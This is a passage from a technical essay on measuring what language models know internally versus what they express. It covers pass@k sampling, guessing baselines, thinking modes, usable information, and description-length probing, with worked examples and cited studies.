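The line between weakly known and unknown facts depends on the number of samples. For the Volvo B58, greedy decoding produces "BMW", and "Volvo" has a probability of 0.012. With ten samples at temperature 1, there is an 89% chance that "Volvo" never appears and the fact counts as unknown. "Volvo" will almost certainly appear in 1,000 samples, so the fact would then count as weakly known. If only "Volvo Buses" counted as correct, the fact would be unknown with either number of samples.

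### How sampling settings change the result

Raising the temperature can increase pass@k a lot. Suppose a model chooses between one right and one wrong answer, each a single token, and the right answer has probability 0.1 at temperature 1. At temperature 0.5, its probability is 0.012 and pass@10 is 0.12. At temperature 2, its probability is 0.25 and pass@10 is 0.94.

If the right answer instead has a probability of 0.9 at temperature 1, the same change in temperature from 0.5 to 2 lowers pass@1 from 0.99 to 0.75 but leaves pass@10 at almost 1. High temperatures are therefore more useful when k is large. For a version of Codex with 679 million parameters, Chen and colleagues found that the best temperature was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100. Raising the temperature further eventually lowers pass@k, because a real vocabulary has many thousands of tokens and most of them make no sense as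 an answer.

Another common setting, top-p, limits sampling to the set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to p. With top-p at 0.8, a model can never produce an answer that starts with a token outside that set, however many samples are drawn. Without such a cutoff, every sequence of tokens has some chance of appearing, so "never" only means "not in any realistic number of samples".

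### Lucky guesses

Sampling many times also gives a model many chances to guess. Suppose a model knows the names of the world's 200 or so capitals but has no idea which belongs to which country. If it guesses at random, the chance that 1,000 guesses include the right capital is

1 − (199/200)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99.3%.

The model would look almost perfect on pass@1,000, although each guess has only a 0.5% chance of being right.

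Yona, Honovich and colleagues (2024), in *Keep Guessing?*, measured how much of the benefit of repeated sampling such guessing could produce. Their baseline never looks at the question. It lists the k most common answers in the dataset's training questions and succeeds if the right answer is on the list. They then rescaled coverage as

(model's coverage − list's coverage) / (1 − list's coverage),

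which is 1 for a model that solves everything, 0 for one that does no better than the list, and negative for one that does worse.

Yona and colleagues first applied this to samples that *Large Language Monkeys* had collected on MATH, a set of competition problems. Pythia-160M, a very small research model, solved 0.27% of the problems with one sample and 57% with 10,000. This gain may not reflect a large hidden ability, because every Pythia model did worse than the list for some number of samples. The researchers also read ten solutions in which the largest Pythia model had reached the right answer, and found that the reasoning was wrong in nine.

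Stronger models did beat the list. With 1,000 samples, Meta's Llama 3 70B covered 97%, compared with 73% for the list, giving the model a rescaled score of 0.89. But ten samples from the model plus 990 answers from the list covered 91%. Yona and colleagues suggest that models either know an answer or can't do much better than informed guessing.

They also tested 128 factual questions from EntityQuestions, the Wikidata-based dataset that *Inside-Out* uses, with all 24 relations represented. At large k, the list beat all four models, including Gemini 1.5 Pro. The result varied greatly between relations. The list beat Gemini Flash on questions about which position an athlete plays, which had only 52 different answers in the training questions. Gemini Flash beat the list on questions about spouses and children, which have thousands of possible answers.

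As Yona and colleagues acknowledge, the list has an advantage in this comparison because it never repeats an answer, whereas 1,000 samples from a model may contain only a few distinct ones. A model that loses to the list was therefore not necessarily guessing, but its coverage is not evidence of knowledge, since a method that ignores the question does as well.

The results support Gekhman and colleagues' decision to use relations with many possible answers. But the breakdown covers only one of their four relations, spouse, so guessing could still matter for the other three. For example, Gemma 2 might produce "Volvo" for the Volvo B58 by copying the word from the question, and a list of common vehicle makers would probably include it too.

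### What 1,000 wrong answers show

Suppose a model has probability p of answering a question correctly on each try. The probability of 1,000 wrong answers in a row is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.003. So if 1,000 samples are all wrong, we can say with 95% confidence that p is below about 0.3%. With 100 wrong samples, the upper limit is about 3%.

A chance below 0.3% of sampling the correct answer can still reflect knowledge. Suppose a model names a person's spouse correctly once in every 1,000 samples. It has a 37% chance of giving no correct answer in 1,000 samples. But a random choice from eight billion people would be right once in eight billion tries, so the model is eight million times more accurate. A fairer baseline would be guessing among common names or people connected to that person, and the model might beat that too.

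Researchers who have the output probabilities can directly calculate the chance of one wording, which is almost zero for "Volvo Buses". Sampling is still useful because it covers every wording of the right answer, including those nobody thought to score.

### Right answers that never appear

Gekhman and colleagues compared the rankings in *Inside-Out* with and without the gold answers they had added by hand. When they ranked answers by output probability, adding the gold answer never made an imperfect ranking perfect, as expected for answers too improbable to appear in 1,000 samples. When they ranked answers with the probe, adding the gold answer raised the share of perfect rankings for all three models on all four relations.

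On 9% of questions, the probe scored the gold answer above every wrong candidate although the model had never generated it. Gekhman and colleagues also counted the questions that met three stricter conditions:

- None of the 1,000 samples was correct.
- The gold answer had a probability below 0.01.
- The probe ranked every correct answer above every wrong one.

On average, 7.2% of questions met all three conditions. The probability condition can explain little of the drop from 9%, because an answer with a probability of 0.01 would be missing from only about one in 23,000 sets of 1,000 samples. The 9% may also include questions like the B58 one, for which the model never produced the gold answer but did produce another correct wording.

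Some of these rankings could be luck. If all of the 9% come from the 56% of questions with no correct sample, the probe ranked the gold answer first on 16% of those questions, or 13% using the stricter figure. A random score would rank the gold answer first about as often if each question had about six to eight candidates. The B58 question has six.

Most spouse questions probably have many candidate answers. The judge and exact matching together labelled about 315,000 distinct answers to roughly 1,300 or 1,400 spouse questions across the three models, or between 220 and 250 per question. With that many candidates, a random score would put the gold answer first less than 0.5% of the time. However, the number of candidates can vary widely between questions, and a question with only two adds as much to the expected number of lucky rankings as 120 questions with 240 each. The right comparison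 is therefore the sum of each question's chance of a lucky ranking. Luck is unlikely to explain more than a small part of the result for spouses, but it could explain more for relations with fewer candidates.

The added gold answers are worded in the database's style, which is a bigger concern than luck. A probe that had learned to prefer database-style names would rank many gold answers highly without detecting any knowledge. The probe's training makes this problem worse, because Gekhman and colleagues kept only training questions for which the greedy answer exactly matched the database, so every correct example also had the database's wording.

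One way to test this would be to add a wrong answer from the same source, such as the gold answer to a different spouse question. If the probe rarely ranked it first, style alone would be a poor explanation. The test would be imperfect, since an unrelated person's name may be easy to reject for other reasons.

### Sampling with thinking switched on

The three models in *Inside-Out* had to answer immediately. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) studied models that can answer with or without thinking first, so they could compare the two modes while keeping the stored knowledge the same. They tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Alibaba's Qwen3-32B on 1,000 questions from SimpleQA-Verified, a difficult set of factual questions, and 1,000 from the four relations in *Inside-Out*. They drew 100 samples per question in each mode and estimated pass@k for every k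 from 1 to 100.

Thinking raised pass@k for every model on both datasets, and the gap between results with and without thinking persisted and often widened as k grew. For Qwen3-32B on SimpleQA-Verified, thinking nearly doubled pass@k at some values of k. If thinking only made fairly likely answers more likely, the gap should have narrowed, because both modes would eventually produce those answers. Gekhman and colleagues conclude that thinking brings out answers that are "effectively unreachable" without it.

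With only 100 samples, though, an answer classed as "unreachable" might appear after a few hundred more. If the chance of a right answer per sample is 0.1% without thinking and 5% with it, pass@100 is about 10% without thinking and 99% with it, but pass@10,000 is almost 100% in both cases. The curves show that thinking makes some rare answers much more common, but not whether the two curves would eventually meet with more samples.

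Sampling settings may also explain part of the result for Qwen3-32B. Its top-p was 0.95 with thinking and 0.8 without, so sampling without thinking excluded more unlikely tokens, which matters most at large k. Gemini 2.5 Flash used the same temperature and top-p in both modes and still did better with thinking.

Breaking complicated questions into steps doesn't seem to be the main reason that thinking helps. About 90% of the questions in SimpleQA-Verified need only one fact. Gekhman and colleagues found no evidence that thinking helped more on questions that need several, though there were too few of these for a precise comparison.

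To test whether the content of the thinking matters, they replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's thinking with the phrase "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Even this raised accuracy:

| | No thinking: pass@1 | Meaningless filler: pass@1 |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA-Verified | 0.206 | 0.262 |
| Four relations from EntityQuestions | 0.457 | 0.554 |

More varied answers alone would not normally raise pass@1, so the increase is good evidence that the model became better at producing the right answer. Using the phrase only once helped less, which suggests that the benefit comes partly from the extra computation of processing more tokens, and not just from being in thinking mode. On SimpleQA-Verified, performance improved up to about 2,000 tokens of filler and then declined.

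Real thinking still worked better than filler. To find out why, Gekhman and colleagues extracted the facts that Gemini 2.5 Flash had written while thinking, removed any that stated the answer to the question, and gave the model the rest with thinking switched off. The remaining facts recovered most of the gain in pass@k and worked much better than filler of the same length.

For example, the model gave the wrong name for the tenth king of Nepal when it answered without thinking. While thinking, it listed all ten kings. When the researchers supplied the facts from that list except the one that gave the answer, the model named the tenth king correctly. This filtering could leave in facts that mention the right answer in another context. Removing those too reduced the benefit, but the remaining facts still worked considerably better than filler.

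In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, Ma and Hewitt (2026) found a similar effect when each model gave a single answer. Forcing three open models to leave their thinking empty lowered their scores on two sets of factual questions by an average of 6.9 points. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B scored 60.1% on trivia questions with thinking and 45.2% without. Some of that drop may come from the unfamiliar format, since these models normally think before they answer. The models in *Thinking to Recall* avoid most of this problem because their developers trained them to answer both with and without thinking.

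Whether sampling can produce an answer therefore depends on the inference mode, meaning the prompt, the sampling settings and whether the model thinks first. *Inside-Out* found no correct sample for 56% of questions, but it sampled three models with one prompt at temperature 1 and had them answer immediately. If the models could think before answering, they might produce some of the answers that the probe ranked first, and those answers would count as external knowledge in that mode.

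Researchers could test this with Qwen3-32B, which has public weights and a thinking mode that can be turned on or off. They could find questions that the model never answers correctly without thinking, use a probe to rank the candidate answers, and then turn thinking on. If thinking recovered the right answer more often when the probe had ranked it first, even among questions with similar numbers of candidates, this would be evidence that the probe's ranking reflected knowledge and not just luck or style.

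## Information that a given observer can use

Rankings and repeated samples show whether a model favours the right answer, but they don't measure hidden states and outputs in a common unit. Information theory provides one, the bit. If half of a set of candidate answers are correct, someone who knows nothing else about a candidate lacks 1 bit of information about its label, the same amount as for the result of a fair coin toss. Measuring knowledge by how much of that bit a hidden state supplies doesn't work with the standard definition of information.

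### Why the standard definition doesn't help

Claude Shannon's 1948 theory measures uncertainty about a label Y by its entropy,

H(Y) = sum over all labels of p(y) × log₂(1/p(y)).

If H(Y | X) is the uncertainty that remains on average for someone who sees X, the mutual information between X and Y is

I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X).

By the data-processing inequality, nothing calculated from X alone can have more mutual information with Y than X has. A model computes its hidden states from the prompt by a fixed calculation, so they can't contain more information about the right answer than the prompt does. For a factual question, the prompt contains all of that information. If a prompt proposes "Volvo Buses" as the maker of the Volvo B58, someone who knew every fact could label the answer "correct" from the prompt alone.

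Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, concluded that BERT's hidden states contain exactly as much information about a sentence's grammar as the sentence itself. They assumed that BERT never gives two different sentences the same hidden states, so one could in principle recover the sentence from them. Under this assumption, we know the result before training any probe to look for grammar in the hidden states.

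Their assumption also seems to hold for modern language models. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that, under mild conditions, different prompts almost surely produce different hidden states at the last token. They compared about 5 billion pairs of prompts and found no pair with the same state. They also recovered 20-token prompts without error from the hidden states at every token of one layer of GPT-2 Small. They conclude that when a probe fails, the information isn't missing.

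However, the proof also covers models with random parameters. By Shannon's measure, an untrained model has as much information about who makes the B58 as Gemma 2 does. The measure allows for an observer that can reconstruct the prompt and look up the answer, so all the knowledge could be in the observer.

Pimentel and colleagues also argued that researchers should use the best-performing probe they can train, however complex it is. A probe's log-loss on one example is −log₂ of the probability it gives to the true label, so a probability of 1 gives a log-loss of 0 bits, 0.5 gives 1 bit and 0.25 gives 2 bits. The average log-loss equals H(Y | X) plus a nonnegative penalty for the probe's errors. Subtracting this average from H(Y) therefore gives a lower bound on the mutual information, and the best probe gives the tightest bound. On this view, finding grammar in a hidden state is no different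 from learning the task.

Their experiments show how far such estimates can be from the true value. They tried to predict the part of speech of each word in eleven languages, training 50 probes for each estimate and keeping the best. In English, the uncertainty was 3.61 bits without any input. It fell to 0.23 bits with BERT's hidden states and 0.39 with fastText vectors, which are the same for a word in every sentence. But in six of the eleven languages, the probes did no better with BERT than with fastText. This could not happen with perfect probes, because BERT's hidden states also identify the word. The probes had failed to learn the best predictor from the available data. Pimentel and colleagues concluded that future work should define how easy information is to extract.

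### Limiting the observer

In *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) had proposed a definition that does this. They specify a class V of predictors, such as all linear classifiers, and ask how well the best one can do. The class is the "observer". They define

- H_V(Y) as the lowest average log-loss that any predictor in V can achieve without an input,
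- H_V(Y | X) as the lowest average log-loss that any predictor in V can achieve when given X,
- I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X) as the usable information.

If V contains every possible function, usable information equals Shannon's mutual information. Xu and colleagues also require that the observer be able to ignore its input, so usable information is never negative. A linear classifier meets this condition because its weights can all be set to zero.

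Suppose half of the candidate answers are correct, and researchers find these losses:

| What the observer sees | Best log-loss | Usable information |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.0 bits | 0 bits |
| The model's output alone | 0.5 bits | 0.5 bits |
| A hidden state, with a linear classifier | 0.4 bits | 0.6 bits |

The gap between internal and external knowledge is then 0.1 bits. The linear classifier gives the true label a geometric mean probability of about 0.76, and the observer of the output gives it about 0.71.

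Unlike mutual information, usable information can increase through computation. In an example from Xu and colleagues, an encrypted message has the same Shannon information about its topic as the original, since unlimited computing power could decrypt it, but a program that reads ordinary text can use only the original. They describe such an increase as a violation of the data-processing inequality. *Data Checklist* (2024) states more carefully that processing makes existing information more usable but creates no new information.

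A small example shows how this could happen inside a language model. Suppose a hidden state contains two numbers. The first, a, is 1 if the vehicle in the question is a bus and 0 if it is a car. The second, b, is 1 if the proposed company makes buses and 0 if it makes cars. The answer is correct if a and b match, and all four combinations are equally common. A linear classifier can't do better than chance, because the weighted sum of a and b can't detect a match, so the usable information is 0. If the next layer also computes the product ab, then

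1 − a − b + 2ab

is 1 for every match and 0 for every mismatch. A linear classifier can now use the full 1 bit, although a and b already determined the label.

To estimate usable information, researchers train a predictor on some examples and measure its log-loss on others. The trained predictor may not be the best in its class, which makes the estimate too low. Xu and colleagues proved that the likely error shrinks with more data and is easier to limit for simpler classes. Log-loss is also sensitive to overfitting, where a predictor fits its training examples too closely. In *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (2021), Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta trained four models for ten rounds on a language task. By the end, usable information had fallen to its lowest level because the models had become less certain of the right labels, though their accuracy had barely declined.

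### Bits for a single answer

Ethayarajh and colleagues also defined a version for single examples, called pointwise V-information (PVI):

PVI(x → y) = log₂ g′[x](y) − log₂ g[∅](y).

Here g′[x](y) is the probability that the best predictor with the input assigns to the true label, and g[∅](y) is the probability that the best predictor without an input assigns to it. The average PVI over the distribution is the usable information. A single PVI is negative if the input makes the prediction worse.

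The probe in *Inside-Out* learned from equal numbers of correct and wrong answers, so the predictor without an input would give each label 0.5. Its scores for the B58 candidates then give these values:

| Candidate | Label | Probability of the true label | PVI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Correct | 0.465 | −0.10 bits |
| Volvo | Correct | 0.080 | −2.64 bits |
| BMW | Wrong | 0.976 | 0.96 bits |
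| BMW Group | Wrong | 0.935 | 0.90 bits |
| BMW engines | Wrong | 0.972 | 0.96 bits |
| Stellantis | Wrong | 0.998 | 1.00 bits |

The probe ranks these answers perfectly, so K is 1, but the PVI of both correct answers is negative and the average PVI is only 0.18 bits. Unlike K, PVI depends on the probe's calibration.

The average PVI of the six candidates is also not the usable information for this question. Ethayarajh and colleagues warn against treating a subset's average PVI as its usable information, because the predictor is the best one for the whole distribution rather than for the subset. The candidates also include twice as many wrong answers as correct ones, unlike the probe's training data.

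A very low PVI can point to a bad label. In a dataset of sentences labelled grammatical or ungrammatical, Ethayarajh and colleagues judged that some of the ten lowest-scoring examples were mislabelled. One was "Cynthia chewed", which was labelled ungrammatical and had a PVI of −3.51 bits. The low value for "Volvo" could have a similar cause, since the "correct" label is debatable because Volvo Cars and Volvo Buses are different companies.

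### What a hidden state adds to the output

Subtracting one observer's usable information from another's doesn't show how much of that information they share. In the worked example, suppose the output settles the label for 50 of 100 candidates and gives no information about the rest, while the hidden state settles it for 60. If those 60 include all 50, the hidden state adds 10 candidates, or 0.1 bits. If only 10 candidates are in both groups, the output and hidden state together settle all 100, and the hidden state adds 0.5 bits. The subtraction gives 0.1 bits in both cases.

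Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, measure the addition directly. They train one probe on a baseline alone, with zeros in place of the hidden state, and another on the baseline and hidden state together. The difference in log-loss estimates

I_V(hidden state → label | baseline) = H_V(label | baseline) − H_V(label | baseline, hidden state).

For hidden knowledge, the baseline would be the model's output. This matters most when the hidden state comes from a middle layer, because later layers may compute something that a linear probe can't extract from that layer. The output could then have more usable information than the hidden state. Subtracting the output's usable information from the hidden state's would give a negative gap, even if the hidden state still added information to the output.

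Hewitt and colleagues measured how much two layers of ELMo, a 2018 language model, reveal about a word's part of speech, using word vectors as the baseline. Subtracting the baseline gave 0.20 bits for the first layer and 0.16 for the second, but conditional probing gave 0.22 and 0.20. The word itself already supplies much of the information that the second layer seemed to have lost.

The result also depends on what counts as the output. If it is only YES or NO, the observer loses any sign of how close the decision was. If it is the probability of every token in the vocabulary, almost nothing is lost. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) proves that these probabilities linearly encode the final hidden state h. For two tokens i and j,

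log(pᵢ / pⱼ) = (wᵢ − wⱼ)·h,

where wᵢ and wⱼ are the weights that the last layer uses for those tokens. With enough tokens, one can solve for h. A linear observer of these log ratios can therefore extract as much as a linear observer of the final hidden state. Any gap must come from an earlier layer or from showing the observer only part of the output.

### What the choice of observer assumes

A stronger observer can extract more information, but it may do computation that the model hasn't done. In the example with buses and cars, a small neural network could get the full bit from a and b by computing the product ab itself. Whether the model "knows" that the company makes the bus then depends on whether storing the two halves of the comparison counts as knowing. A linear observer can get the full bit only if the model has already made the comparison.

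A stronger observer could also contain relevant knowledge itself. For example, a probe built from a second language model might already encode who makes the B58, so the hidden state would only need to identify the question and the candidate answer.

A weak observer, by contrast, can miss information that a representation contains. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) points out that a representation can contain a lot of information about a label in a nonlinear form, even if a linear predictor can use little of it. A low result therefore doesn't show that the model lacks the fact. Researchers can also measure code length, which increases with how much the observer must learn, but they still have to choose the kind of observer.

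One argument for a particular class of observers is that they resemble the part of the model that would use the information. In *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2022) applied this to attention heads, the components that combine information from different tokens. They estimated that an average English sentence contains 31.2 bits of information about its grammatical structure. A newly trained probe with the form of an attention head extracted 28.0 bits from BERT's hidden states, while a more restricted probe extracted 23. BERT's own attention heads didn't strongly reproduce that structure, so BERT may use less than the 28.0 bits an attention head could use.

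For factual questions, this principle favours linear probes at the last layer, where the model converts a hidden state into token scores linearly. It gives less guidance for middle layers, where the equivalent observer would be all the remaining layers with newly trained parameters. Such an observer could easily learn facts of its own.

*Representation in large language models* (2025) argues on philosophical grounds that a hidden state represents something only if the model can use the information. It treats the success of a small probe as a simple test of this, but that success shows only that the probe can use the information. To show that the model can use it, we would need evidence about what the later layers do with it.

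Others doubt that any class is correct in general. Hewitt and colleagues treat the choice as a hypothesis about how a model encodes a property. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) studies a related method that matches a network's internal states to the steps of an algorithm. It proves that, under reasonable assumptions, sufficiently powerful maps can match any network to any algorithm, and it finds no principled way to balance a map's complexity against its accuracy. In practice, linear maps may be adequate. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known case in which a pretrained large language model represents a causal variable nonlinearly, although small networks sometimes do. But most researchers search with linear maps, so they could easily miss such a case.

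### Bounded observers in recent work

*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* uses this framework to define knowing as what a linear observer can predict from a hidden state, and expressing as what one can predict from the answer. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) instead uses Shannon's measure to study models that fail to use information in their hidden states. It defines routing efficiency as

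information in the output / information in the hidden state.

In the worked example, if the prompt determines the label, the hidden state contains the full 1 bit of Shannon information about it, so the efficiency is 0.5 / 1, or 50%. It would be 0.5 / 0.6, or 83%, if the denominator were the information a linear observer can use. By the argument of Pimentel and colleagues, the Shannon information depends only on the prompt and would be the same for an untrained model. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* proposes using probes to put a lower bound on the Shannon information, and that bound does depend on how the model has arranged the information.

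Another approach limits an observer's computing time instead of the form of its predictors. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) divides the information in a dataset into patterns that such an observer can learn, called epiplexity, and a remainder that it can't predict. A rough estimate of epiplexity is the area between a model's training loss curve and its final loss. This measures what a model can learn from a whole dataset, not what its hidden state contains about one answer. It may also be a poor measure of factual knowledge, because a randomly generated key has almost no learnable pattern, and the name of an obscure person's spouse may have little more.

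## Knowledge measured by the bits needed to learn the labels

A probe's final accuracy doesn't show how much training the probe needed. Suppose probes on two layers of a model both judge 95% of answers correctly, but one needed ten labelled answers to reach that accuracy and the other needed ten thousand. Correctness is probably easy to read from the layer whose probe needed ten. The other probe may have learned most of the task from its labels. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) calls this the problem of "classifier knowledge".

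One solution is to count the bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the hidden states. This code length includes the bits needed to find a good predictor, while usable information depends only on how well the best predictor in a class does.

### Sending labels with a shared probe

The idea comes from the minimum description length principle, which Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978. Under this principle, the best model of a dataset is the one that minimises

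bits to describe the model + bits to describe the data using the model.

A complicated rule is therefore worth using only if it saves more bits on the data than it takes to describe.

Listing every weight of a neural network would take far too many bits, so prequential coding describes the network indirectly. Suppose Alice and Bob both have the hidden states for a list of answers, but only Alice has the labels. They start with identical untrained probes and agree on a training procedure, including any random choices.

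1. The probe takes the first hidden state and assigns a probability to each possible label.
2. Alice sends the true label. If the probe gave it probability p, this takes log₂(1/p) bits.
3. Bob decodes the label using the probabilities from his own copy of the probe.
4. Both train their copies on that label, so the copies stay identical, and they move on to the next hidden state.

The prequential code length is the total,

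log₂(1/p₁) + log₂(1/p₂) + … + log₂(1/pₙ),

where pᵢ is the probability that the probe gives to the i-th label after training on the earlier ones. Bob ends up with all the labels and the trained probe, although Alice never sent any weights. In practice nobody sends anything. Researchers just add up the probe's losses on labels it hasn't trained on yet.

Suppose that half of 10,000 answers are correct, and that each label takes 1 bit to encode until the probe has learned the task and 0.1 bits afterwards. If the probe needs ten labels, the code length is 10 + 9,990 × 0.1 = 1,009 bits. If it needs all 10,000, the code length is 10,000 bits, even though the final accuracy is the same.

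### Real labels and random labels

Voita and Titov (2020) applied this method to ELMo's hidden states in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, where they call it the online code. Retraining after every label would be slow, so they trained probes on ten amounts of data, from 0.1% to 50% of the total, and used each probe to code the labels between that amount and the next.

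The experiment compared real parts of speech with random tags, where each distinct word gets one randomly chosen tag and keeps it in every sentence. ELMo can't have learned these random tags, so a probe has to memorise them word by word. The table shows results for about 950,000 words, with code lengths in thousands of bits.

| | Real tags: accuracy | Random tags: accuracy | Real tags: online code | Random tags: online code |
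|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 0 | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 | 302 |
| Layer 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 | 515 |
| Layer 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 | 717 |

At layer 0, the probe is more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones, but the random tags take 75% more bits. Voita and Titov tried ten probe designs on this layer. Eight were more accurate on the random tags, but all ten gave a shorter code for the real tags.

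Accuracy may be measuring something different here, rather than giving the wrong answer as they say. Layer 0 gives a word the same vector in every sentence. That vector is enough to identify the word's random tag, but not always its real part of speech, which can depend on the sentence. The vector can therefore determine the random tags more fully than the parts of speech, even though the probe needs more bits to learn them.

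Voita and Titov also used a variational code, in which Alice describes the probe's weights explicitly but only as precisely as necessary. She sends a probability distribution β over the weights, at a total cost of

KL(β ‖ α) + average bits for the labels with weights drawn from β.

Here α is a distribution that Alice and Bob agreed on beforehand, and KL(β ‖ α) measures how far β departs from it, in bits. The training method also removes unneeded units from the probe. The layer 0 probe started with two hidden layers of 1,000 units each. It kept 33 and 49 units for the real tags, and 214 and 137 for the random ones.

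Code length was also more stable than accuracy. With one random seed, accuracy was 97.48% for layer 1 and 97.31% for layer 2. With another seed, it was 97.38% and 97.48%, so the order reversed. The code for layer 1 was clearly shorter across all five seeds.

The two kinds of code usually agreed, but not always. Voita and Titov compared ELMo with a version that had random weights above layer 0. When the task was to decide whether two phrases refer to the same thing, layer 2 of the trained model had a shorter online code (55,000 bits against 65,000) but a slightly longer variational code (56,800 against 54,300). This was the only one of the seven tasks in the comparison with true-or-false labels, the kind a test of factual knowledge would use.

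### Why the amount of data matters

A code can be short because the probe learns quickly or because its eventual loss is low, and the balance between these depends on the number of labels. Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, found that this can reverse a ranking. They coded parts of speech from ELMo's layers, with lengths in nats, each about 1.44 bits:

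| | Code length, 461 labels | Code length, 474,838 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 0 | 885 | 92,403 |
| Layer 1 | 1,009 | 52,649 |
| Layer 2 | 1,018 | 65,469 |

Layer 0 has the shortest code with 461 labels and the longest with 474,838. Whitney and colleagues propose surplus description length, which counts only the loss above the best achievable level:

SDL = sum over all i of (Lᵢ − L_best).

Here Lᵢ is the expected loss on the i-th label, and the sum continues as if there were unlimited data. Since nobody usually knows the best achievable loss, they replace it with a tolerance ε that counts as good enough:

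SDL(ε) = sum over all i of max(0, Lᵢ − ε).

Two invented hidden states, A and B, show how the measures differ. The table gives average losses in bits.

| Label | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: loss | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 2.8 |
| B: loss | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 3.8 |
| A: loss above 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.2 |
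| B: loss above 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.5 |

After eight labels, A has the shorter code. If A's loss then stays at 0.2 and B's at 0.1, both codes reach 4.8 bits at 18 labels, and B's is shorter after that. With ε = 0.2, the surplus stays at 1.2 bits for A and 2.5 bits for B as more labels are added.

However, the surplus depends heavily on ε. With ε = 0.1, B's surplus is 3.0 bits, but A's is infinite because each additional label adds 0.1 bits. With ε = 0.05, both are infinite. The measure avoids depending on dataset size by requiring researchers to choose what loss counts as success.

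On ELMo, with a tolerance of ε = 0.1 nats, the surplus was 2,765 nats for layer 1 and 7,070 for layer 2. Layer 0 never reached the tolerance, so its 40,883 nats are only a lower bound. This makes the method useful for detecting when there is too little data to judge a representation. Another measure, excess description length, replaces the unknown best loss with the final predictor's loss on new examples.

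Whitney and colleagues suggest training a large model on the raw inputs and setting ε to its loss on new examples. This works badly for isolated facts. The raw input would be the text of a question and a proposed answer, and a model trained only on labelled answers about other vehicles couldn't infer who makes the Volvo B58. Its loss would stay near 1 bit, and with ε that high, almost any hidden state would have a surplus close to zero. A pretrained model would do better, but then ε would depend on which facts it had learned.

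### What the bits say about the learned predictor

It is tempting to divide a prequential code into bits that describe the trained probe and bits that describe the remaining randomness in the labels. In the example, A's losses above its final level of 0.2 add up to 1.2 bits, and B's losses above 0.1 add up to 3.0. After at least eight labels, the code lengths are

A: 1.2 + 0.2n

B: 3.0 + 0.1n.

In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) use this division to predict what a neural network will learn. If one input contained both signals, a learner that minimised total code length would use A's signal with fewer than 18 labels and B's with more. They tested this on coloured images of handwritten digits, where networks had to say whether a digit was above or below 5. Colour was an easier cue than the digit's shape but a less reliable one. Networks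 relied on colour when trained on few images and on shape when trained on many. Across this and a second set-up, the predicted and observed switching points correlated at 0.976, though the networks switched gradually.

The division is only approximate, because Alice encodes only the labels, not the probe directly. Finzi and colleagues call it heuristic and also use a more rigorous method, requential coding, in which a student network learns from labels that a teacher network generates. The code length is the accumulated difference between the two networks' predictions. The prequential estimate is usually larger than the requential one, but the two correlate well across datasets.

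Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) partly justify the division in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*. They define regret as the prequential code length minus the final network's total loss on the same labels. They prove that, under one condition, the expected regret is at least the expected description length of the trained weights, which measures how much the weights depend on the labels. The condition can fail if the network fits the labels poorly or if its weights almost uniquely identify the labels. In their tests on one set of images, three of 99 networks had negative regret, and all three were badly underfitted.

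The theorem may not cover many correctness probes. A linear probe on several thousand numbers can usually memorise about that many labels, which could break the condition. Yang and colleagues also leave language models to future work. Even where the theorem holds, it describes the probe's weights rather than the language model's. A low regret means that the probe had little to learn from the labels, while any facts stored in the language model would show up as a low loss on new labels.

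### When each fact is separate

Parts of speech follow general patterns, so labels for some words help to predict labels for others. Facts don't follow such patterns, and Bob can't work out who makes the B58 from knowing who makes ten other buses. If the hidden states contained nothing relevant, each new fact would require about 1 bit, however many labels he had already received.

This makes a short code for factual questions informative. If every question is about different people or things, the probe can't shorten the code by learning the facts one at a time, so it has to use something the answers share. Each word's random tag is also like a separate fact, and the probe predicted the tags accurately only because it saw the same words repeatedly.

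However, the shared signal could be something other than correctness, such as confidence or a superficial feature like names written in the style of a database. In the earlier example with 200 questions, a probe that detected only whether the model knew the answer had a K of 0. Once trained, that probe would still need only about 0.38 bits per label, compared with almost 1 bit without any input.

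A fairer test would use pairs, as knowledge-aware probing does. Bob would get one correct and one wrong answer to each question, and Alice would tell him which is which, so detecting the model's confidence about the question would save no bits. His probe could still shorten the code by detecting how strongly the model favours each answer, which the output scores might already show. Giving Bob those scores from the start, as in conditional probing, would show how many more bits the hidden states save.

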